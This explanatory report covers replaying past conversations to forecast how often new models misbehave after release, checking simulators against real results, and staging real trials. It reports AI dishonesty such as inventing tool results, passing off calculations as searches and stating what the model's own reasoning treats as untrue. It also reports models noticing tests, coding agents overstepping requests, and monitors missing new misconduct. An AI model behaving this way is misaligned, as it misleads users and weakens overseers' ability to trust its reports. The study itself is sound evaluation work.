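4. Freeze the measures and forecast. For each fault, the shop writes instructions for a language model that acts as grader, then stops changing them. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check after release. The shop runs the same graders on real conversations with the new agent. It also looks for any important fault that the list left out.

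With random sampling, each situation appears about as often as in real work, so the shop doesn't have to estimate those frequencies separately. GPT-5.2 also suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones. The last step shows the shop whether its forecast was wrong. In a forum post about their paper, Williams and colleagues say that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

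### How well the forecasts did

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The results may not hold for those users and conversations.

They tracked 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 graded every reply, both simulated and real. Agreement between forecast and outcome therefore shows that the replay reproduced GPT-5's count of faults, which is only as accurate as GPT-5's grading.

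For harmful content, the researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of violations changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the five cases that only the replay got right involved extremism, where the hard prompts had produced no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven.

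Across 20 faults and three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast will correlate well, though, because some faults are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that rates would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

The table shows some of those rates per 100,000 replies.

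| Fault | "No change" forecast (GPT-5.2's real rate) | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
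| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The replay correctly forecast a threefold rise in misstated tool results, which "no change" missed. But it did much worse on invented facts. Overall, it had a better score than "no change" on 11 of the 20 faults but a slightly worse average. For a forecast rate p and K flagged replies out of N, the score was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Being wrong by a given factor raises the score more when the fault is common, so the poor forecast for invented facts raised it considerably.

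The researchers had predicted in advance that the replay would beat "no change", but the results did not support this (p = 0.66). They calculated the p-value by trying every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the differences for each fault. About 66% of the combinations favoured the replay at least as much as the real results did.

When a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay had the smaller error for 8 of 11 faults. When the rate changed less, it did so for only 3 of 9. Large changes matter most to developers, but they don't know before release which rates will change that much. A developer could sensibly start from the old rate and investigate any large predicted change.

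The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but OpenAI made the final ones after the model's release. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Williams and colleagues later found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look less accurate than it was. Before they corrected this and an error in the hard-prompt forecasts, the comparison with "no change" gave p = 0.20.

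### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking, in which a model does a calculation in the browser tool and presents it as a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit would have caught it if they had run it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was common enough to be fairly easy to find.

For GPT-5.4, the actual rate of this fault was about 21 times the forecast (35.2 compared with 1.7). Chance can't explain a difference this large. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replayed conversations, it was based on about three cases, while the actual rate would have produced about 70.

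A replay can go wrong because its environment differs from the live service or because the sampled conversations differ from those the new model will meet. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers messages from its own, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

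r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right is the error from the conversations, since only their source changes, and the second is the error from the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. As an invented example, suppose the real rate is 40, replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 30. The factors are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the forecast is only 25% too low because two larger errors partly cancel.

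In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The paper calls this good news, because engineers can improve the replay more easily than they can predict how users will change. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. A developer who sees a large predicted rise still can't be sure whether it comes from the model or the software.

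The choice of conversations to replay also matters. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the weekly variation, but it is still a reason to sample from the most recent weeks.

By July 2026, OpenAI had started comparing one simulation with another so that errors common to both would cancel out. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, compares a replay by GPT-5.6 Sol with one by GPT-5.5. It forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health will fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without adjusting for the number of tests. If there were ten independent categories and no real changes, about one would appear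 significant by chance.

The card also reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its real rates, typically to within a factor of 1.2. Developers can run this useful check on the old model before releasing a new one. But OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had changed its software too much.

### How many conversations it takes to see a rare fault

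If a fault occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of replies, or 3 in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of 100,000 replies is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 95%. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate p takes about 3/p replies.

| Real rate of the fault | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
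|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 39% | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million |

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure faults rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

Estimating how often a fault occurs takes many more replies than finding it once. If the fault occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 will contain three cases on average, but often one or five. To bring the standard error down to 20% of the rate, the evaluator needs about 25 cases, or about 830,000 replies. An evaluator who finds no cases shouldn't forecast a rate of zero. The researchers used (K + ½)/(N + 1) as the forecast for K cases in N replies, which gives 0.05% for no cases in 1,000.

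The grader's mistakes also matter more when a fault is rare. If a grader wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 10,000, it adds about 10 false cases per 100,000, which is twice the rate of extremism measured for GPT-5.4. People should read the flagged replies before anyone acts on a rate that low.

The formula also assumes that the audit recognises the fault when it appears. If it recognises a share s of cases, p becomes ps, so an audit that misses half the cases needs twice as many replies. For an unfamiliar fault, s may be low. OpenAI tested how the monitor that checks its coding agents would handle new types of misconduct by removing known types from the monitor's instructions, one at a time (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them level 3, and human reviewers mainly read cases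 at levels 3 and 4.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare faults by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose customers change their bank details in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those and nowhere else. The fault occurs only once in 10 million conversations overall, but replaying about 30,000 of the conversations about bank details gives a 95% chance of seeing it. The method fails if the fault comes from a new tool that no past conversation includes.

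### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a chat conversation mostly requires its text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, run programs or contact other systems. Recreating those systems as they were is often impractical, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 make up the tools' replies. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had run the original sessions, and GPT-5.5, then unreleased, took over for the last turn. The tool simulator had four aids:

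- The original session. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code from the time of the session. The simulator can run commands on this copy when they don't need a network or other outside systems.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other sessions, which shows what a given tool's output usually looks like.
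- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up but change nothing.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This doesn't prove that the simulation gives accurate rates of misconduct. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, improving the judge as well, and a different judge might detect differences that this one misses. More importantly, a simulator can omit a rare event that causes most of the misconduct. Suppose a tool breaks down in 1% of real sessions, these breakdowns lead to 90% of the agent's misconduct, and the simulated tools never break down. A judge that spots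 every breakdown and guesses otherwise will still pick the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time (0.99 × 50%), even though the replay understates misconduct by a factor of ten.

The danger is realistic, since unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. These failures also make models suspect they are being tested. One reply in the forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that this is why models mention tests less often in replayed chats than in real ones. The original session helps the simulator reproduce such failures, but less so when the new agent takes a different path from the old one.

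Comparing rates of misconduct in simulation and in real use is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, the simulated rates were similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). OpenAI had less evidence for GPT-5.5, because a forecast for a new model also depends on how the simulator handles actions that the old model never took.

GPT-5.5 was forecast to misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the misconduct was minor, such as treating existing work as its own or starting to make changes when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached level 3 in about 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. The monitor gave a rating of level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time on 21 real sessions that OpenAI's staff had rated as level 3, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline sessions.

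OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, or the grader may have missed more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and a grader that relies on a model's reasoning to detect deception could miss more of it when that reasoning is less readable.

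### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't sample private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of fault rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show a fault less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

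Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the study to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to estimate its rate precisely. Replaying the old conversations revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the models in the original chats never did it.

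The forecasts were much worse for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task or to be working in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other faults. It isn't clear what scale they used, because they also report an average error factor of 3.6 for a group of eight faults that includes these six. Forecasts for the six were significantly worse in a separate statistical test. The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agentic work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

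Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error factor from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader often needs to know that a model was uncertain to detect that it concealed its uncertainty.

WildChat also allows comparisons between companies, because anyone can run the same conversations through any model. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of them through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag replies it judged misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, the program that invents high-stakes scenarios, the two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. Ordinary chats might therefore provide some information about behaviour in dangerous situations. But Petri's overall score may depend mostly on everyday faults such as making things up, in which case the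 agreement is weak evidence about serious ones. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

### What a single reply leaves out

The replay stops after one reply, so nobody answers the new model. Suppose the shop's new agent asks for a photo of the broken headphones where the old one paid immediately. The replay records the request, but it can't show whether the customer would send a photo, give up or get angry. It also can't show whether the agent would then accept a photo of someone else's headphones.

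The earlier part of the conversation also comes from the old agent. If the old agent had already asked for the order number, the replay doesn't test whether the new one would ask. Developers can detect some of these differences by comparing old conversations with those from after the release, which include the new model's own earlier replies. In the GPT-5.4 study, the errors in that comparison were at most about a factor of 2.5.

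The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, which is some evidence that one reply is enough for these 20 faults. However, their graders judged only the last reply, both before and after release, so neither measurement was designed to capture harm that builds up over a conversation. OpenAI tests for such harm separately. Simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional dependence, and graders check every reply. Those users are deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

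A rate per reply can also make a fault seem rarer than it is for users. At 35.2 per 100,000 replies, calculator hacking affects about 0.35% of conversations with ten replies, if each reply carries the same independent risk. A shop with 50,000 such conversations a month would have about 175 affected customers.

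## Checking a simulator against real results

OpenAI could measure the errors in its replay forecasts because it later counted the same faults in real conversations. Without a comparison like that, an evaluator doesn't know how far a simulated score is from the real one. The most direct check is to compare the same agent's results on the same tasks in simulation and in the real world. Roboticists have published many such comparisons since 2025, and regulators expect similar evidence from makers of self-driving cars.

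### A paired comparison, step by step

Suppose the shop has built a simulator and wants to know whether it can use it to choose its next refund agent. It would proceed as follows:

1. Name the decision. The shop will switch agents if a new one gets at least 3 points more refunds right. A simulator that misjudges the difference between agents by 5 points can't support that decision, however realistic it looks.
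2. Choose the real measure. The shop uses the share of refunds that a senior employee, reading the full record, judges correct. The same person scores the simulated refunds by the same rules, ideally without knowing which cases are simulated. Repeat complaints might matter more to the shop, but its simulated customers cease to exist when the conversation ends, so the simulator can't produce that measure.
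3. Draw the sample. The shop picks real cases at random from the work the agent will do and keeps them from whoever builds the simulator. If the builder adjusts the simulated customers until they match these cases, agreement on the same cases proves little.
4. Run the pairs. The agent has the same model version, instructions and tools in both settings. A robotics team can put the objects back on the table and let every robot policy attempt every task, but a customer can have her complaint settled only once. The shop therefore gives each real case to one agent at random, then rebuilds the case in the simulator for that agent. It runs each simulated case several times and averages the results.
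5. Report how well the rankings agree, the average error, and the error for each important type of case.
6. Set the range of use. The shop writes down the agents, customers and tasks that the comparison covered, such as refunds of up to $200 requested in English by web chat.
7. Repeat the comparison when anything in that description changes. An update to the language model that plays the customer also counts as a change, even if the agent stays the same.

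### Measuring agreement

The fifth step needs more than one number. The invented agents A, B and C scored 90%, 80% and 85% in simulation and 80%, 70% and 60% in reality. The average error, or bias, is the mean of each agent's simulated score minus its real score, which here is (10 + 10 + 25)/3, or 15 points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robots in a learned video world, calls this the mean bias error.

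The correlation between the simulated and real scores is 0.5. But correlation measures whether the scores rise together along a line, and *SimFoundry* (2026) points out that this doesn't directly test whether the ranking is right. If three agents are very poor and three are very good, the correlation can be close to 1 even though the simulator puts the three good ones in the wrong order. Roboticists therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation:

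MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of agents, and vᵢⱼ is the difference between the real scores of agents i and j if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Agent A is ranked correctly against both others, so its value is 0. B and C are in the wrong order and their real scores differ by 10 points, so each has a value of 10. The average is 6.7 points, and a perfect ranking would give 0. The measure penalises a simulator more for confusing a good agent with a bad one than for confusing two that are nearly equal.

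Combining results from different tasks can make a simulator look better than it is. *H2RBench* (2026) compared only four methods on each task, too few for a stable rank correlation, so it calculated one correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task. A correlation calculated this way can be high simply because the simulator reproduces which tasks are difficult. *H2RBench* also calculated the rank violation separately for each task, which avoids this problem.

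The simulator's error is harder to measure for a subgroup than overall because each subgroup has fewer cases. Suppose that across 100 paired cases, the success rate is 78% in simulation and 62% in reality, an error of 16 points. The standard error of that gap is about 4 to 6 points, depending on how often the paired results agree. If only ten of the customers wrote in Chinese, the standard error for that group would be 12 to 20 points, so a 16-point error could easily be chance. The shop should draw extra cases from any group it is worried about, then weight each group by its real share in the overall figure.

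### What robot studies found

Robot simulators often rank policies correctly but misjudge how often the policies succeed. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a real scene in simulation and runs the same policies in both. It ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. However, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 points below the real one in every case except one. A random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six, so the rankings are weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) predicted success rates more accurately, with an average error of 2.41 points. Its only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success.

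Learned video worlds have produced similar results. *WorldEval* (2025) trained a video model on 1,400 recordings of real robots and reports a strong correlation between policies' scores in the model and their real performance. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* also tested whether its video model could predict what makes a task harder. The researchers edited pictures of a scene to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. All five policies tested on unfamiliar objects did badly, which made it hard to tell whether the model could rank them.

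An average can hide large differences between conditions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real runs of five robot policies on nine tasks. It varied the lighting or image quality, the object layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object itself. The table shows the rank correlation between simulation and reality, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

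| Simulator | Lighting and image | Layout | Wording | New object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed. When the lighting or image changed, it ranked the best real-world policy fourth and the worst second. A developer who knew only its average of 0.58 might trust it to compare policies under those visual changes. These figures are uncertain. With five policies, a random order would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and each policy's real-world score for each type of change comes from only about 45 runs.

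The same researchers found that policy rankings in REALM depended less on the details of a task than success rates did. When they replaced a banana with a carrot, a hot dog and three other objects, the success rates changed but the order of the policies didn't. They also raised REALM's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.88 by training the policies a little in the simulator before the test. Without this training, a policy may score badly because the simulated images are unfamiliar, and such a score is weak evidence of how it will do on a real table. The researchers warn that too much training fits the policy to fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change.

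The evidence is less encouraging for safety. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a robot arm completed its task and whether it broke a safety rule on the way, for example by knocking something over while opening a drawer. The study compared three policies in four matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each of the 12 combinations.

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and reality |
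|---|---|
| Completed the task | 0.91 |
| Completed the task without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Broke a rule | 0.09 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe each policy is. The claim about which policy is safer may be too strong. A policy has to complete the task to count as completing it safely, so the correlation of 0.88 may mostly reflect skill. When policies were ranked by how often they broke a rule, the simulated order matched the real one in only two of six cases. This weak agreement on rule-breaking could have other causes. On one of the two tasks, no policy broke a rule in the main simulated tests, which left little variation to compare. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person scored the real runs while a program scored the simulated ones.

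The simulator did reproduce the type of accident, since a robot knocked over the same object in both settings. The refund shop should validate each measure separately, because a simulator that accurately predicts the share of correct refunds may still be useless for predicting payments to the wrong person.

### Rules for self-driving cars and other engineered systems

Makers of self-driving cars use simulation because they can't stage thousands of near-collisions on real roads, but regulators accept the results only with evidence that the simulator is accurate. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. It requires manufacturers to show that their simulations correlate with physical tests within the specific area of use, according to *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*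 (2024). A manufacturer that has checked its simulator for motorways would therefore need to check it again before using it for city streets.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) has one part on judging the credibility of virtual test tools and another on what manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in service. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). A proposed amendment to a companion regulation would also require them to document what each simulator covers and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

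Simulation is only one part of the evidence. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) explains that the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

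Engineers in other fields also check more than whether simulated results match real ones. They ask who built the model, whether its users understand it, and whether someone else could trace its data and settings. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, rates such factors separately so that a good result on one doesn't hide a weakness in another. ASME V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, calls for more evidence if a decision depends heavily on the model or if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. By that reasoning, the shop can use a lightly tested simulator to drop weak agents before a real trial, but it needs much stronger evidence if the simulator alone will decide which agent may pay refunds.

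### Conditions that language-model agents don't yet meet

Simulators are harder to check against real results for agents that serve customers or work in offices than for cars and robots. Engineers can measure a tyre's grip or a camera's delay and check that part of the simulator on its own. Nobody can measure a customer's patience in the same way, so an evaluator has to judge a simulated customer by its overall behaviour.

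The agent is also less stable than a car, which has a numbered software release. The suppliers of the language models behind the agent and the simulated customer may update either model without the shop's involvement.

Studies that report both real and simulated results for several agents are also scarce. Zhou and colleagues compared real and simulated customers using only one agent, so their study can't show whether a simulator ranks agents correctly. The robot studies compare at least three policies, which is still a small number.

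General agents have no clear area of use either. A regulator can limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather, but a general agent may receive any request a person can type. The shop can solve this problem by restricting its agent to refunds and passing everything else to staff, but the developer of the underlying model can't, because its customers will use the model for work the developer hasn't tested.

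### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can help an evaluator estimate a real success rate if she corrects it with a small number of paired results. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Scientists first used it to combine many computer predictions with a few measurements they trusted, for example to estimate how many galaxies are spirals when people have labelled only a small share of the pictures. For a simulator, the formula is

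estimate = simulated mean + average of (real − simulated) on the paired tasks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated runs. On 100 other tasks, which the shop runs in both settings, it succeeds 78% of the time in simulation and 62% in reality. The estimated real success rate is 80 + (62 − 78), or 64%. This is slightly higher than the 62% from the real runs because the 100 paired tasks were a little harder in simulation than those in the 10,000 runs.

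How precise the estimate is depends on whether the same tasks succeed in both settings. The squared standard error is

Var(simulated)/10,000 + Var(real − simulated)/100

If the outcomes agree as much as the two success rates allow, 62 of 100 tasks succeed in both settings, 22 fail in both, and 16 succeed only in simulation. The variance of the difference is then 0.16 × 0.84, or about 0.134. If the outcomes are unrelated, the variance of the difference is the sum of the variances of the real and simulated results, or about 0.407.

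| Method | Standard error | Real runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs alone | 4.9 points | 100 |
| Combined, with outcomes agreeing as far as possible | 3.7 points | 173 |
| Combined, with unrelated outcomes | 6.4 points | 58 |

With a good simulator, 100 real runs therefore give an estimate as precise as about 173 real runs would alone, while a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise than using only the 100 real runs. In this example, the simulator helps only if the correlation between the paired outcomes is above about 0.43. The shop can check this by counting the tasks that fail in simulation but succeed in reality. If there are four or fewer, the combined estimate is more precise than the real runs alone, and if there are five, the two are about equally precise.

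Adding simulated runs soon stops reducing the standard error. In the favourable case, it is 3.9 points with 1,000 runs and 3.7 with either 10,000 or a million, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm. They had trained one policy only on putting a tomato on a plate, and wanted to know how well it would handle other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, generated a 3D model of each from a photograph, and tested the policy on both the real objects and the models. They then drew 60 of these object-model pairs at random, added up to 700 simulated objects from other collections, and repeated the draw 100 times.

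The correlation between the paired scores averaged 0.72. Adding the simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the researchers' measure, achieving this with the real robot alone would have taken over 25% more effort. With a more general policy and four starting positions for the object, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers left out the most difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. It had reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but not the smaller differences among the easy ones.

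An evaluator can protect herself by giving the simulator a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

estimate = real mean + λ × (mean of the separate simulated runs − simulated mean on the paired tasks)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The best λ is close to 0 when simulated and real outcomes are unrelated. But if she estimates λ from the same few pairs, the confidence interval may be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that also estimates the simulator's usefulness from the data, and in some cases adding simulated runs made its intervals less likely to contain the true value.

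The method also requires the shop to choose the paired tasks at random from the same range of tasks as the simulated runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to fine robotic work, selects its real trials this way. If the shop pairs only easy refunds, the correction will be right only for easy refunds. Some researchers instead choose the most informative real trials one at a time. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with a limit of 100 trials, varying the camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Results from trials chosen this way can't be used directly in the formula above, because they would over-represent the difficult cases.

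A correction for agent A would be wrong for agent C, so the shop needs new pairs for each new agent, or at least enough to check that the old correction still fits.

### Staging the real trials

Some effects don't appear in any single case, so comparing simulated and real cases in pairs can't reveal them. People adapt to an agent, small mistakes accumulate, and faults occur that nobody thought to simulate. If 1% of customers discover that a certain phrase always gets them a refund, and the number doubles each month, 32% will know the phrase after five months, but only 2% will know it at the end of a one-month trial. Staff adapt too, and may stop reading the agent's decisions carefully after the first few hundred correct ones.

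The shop can limit the harm by introducing the agent in stages:

1. Run the agent beside a human without letting it act. The agent reads each real request and records what it would do, while a member of staff decides the case without seeing the agent's answer. A second employee judges the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the agent. This costs customers nothing, but it tests only separate decisions, because the customer is always replying to the human.
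2. Release the agent for a small, reversible part of the work. If it may pay up to 300 refunds of at most $20 each, the shop can't lose more than $6,000 in refunds. If all 300 turn out to be correct, the real error rate for such refunds is probably below 1%.
3. Run a randomised trial. The shop assigns customers to the agent or to staff at random and compares results that appear later, such as repeat complaints. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 2,200 customers in each group.
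4. Keep monitoring after full release. Staff review a random sample of cases as well as the complaints, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

A randomised trial can miss how customers adapt to the agent if they talk to one another. Someone assigned to the agent may post a successful phrase online, and customers assigned to staff may then try it too, making the two groups look more alike. The shop could instead assign whole regions to the agent or to staff. The number of regions would then matter more than the number of customers, since everyone in a region may learn the same phrase at the same time.

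The shop needs to set a stopping rule before monitoring begins. If the agent normally gets 2% of refunds wrong, a monthly sample of 200 will contain about four errors. If the shop suspends the agent whenever it finds ten or more, it will do so by mistake in fewer than 1% of months. If the error rate rose to 6%, the shop would catch the problem within the first month about three times in four. Staff can then rebuild the sampled cases in the simulator and run the paired comparison again to see whether the simulator would have predicted the change.
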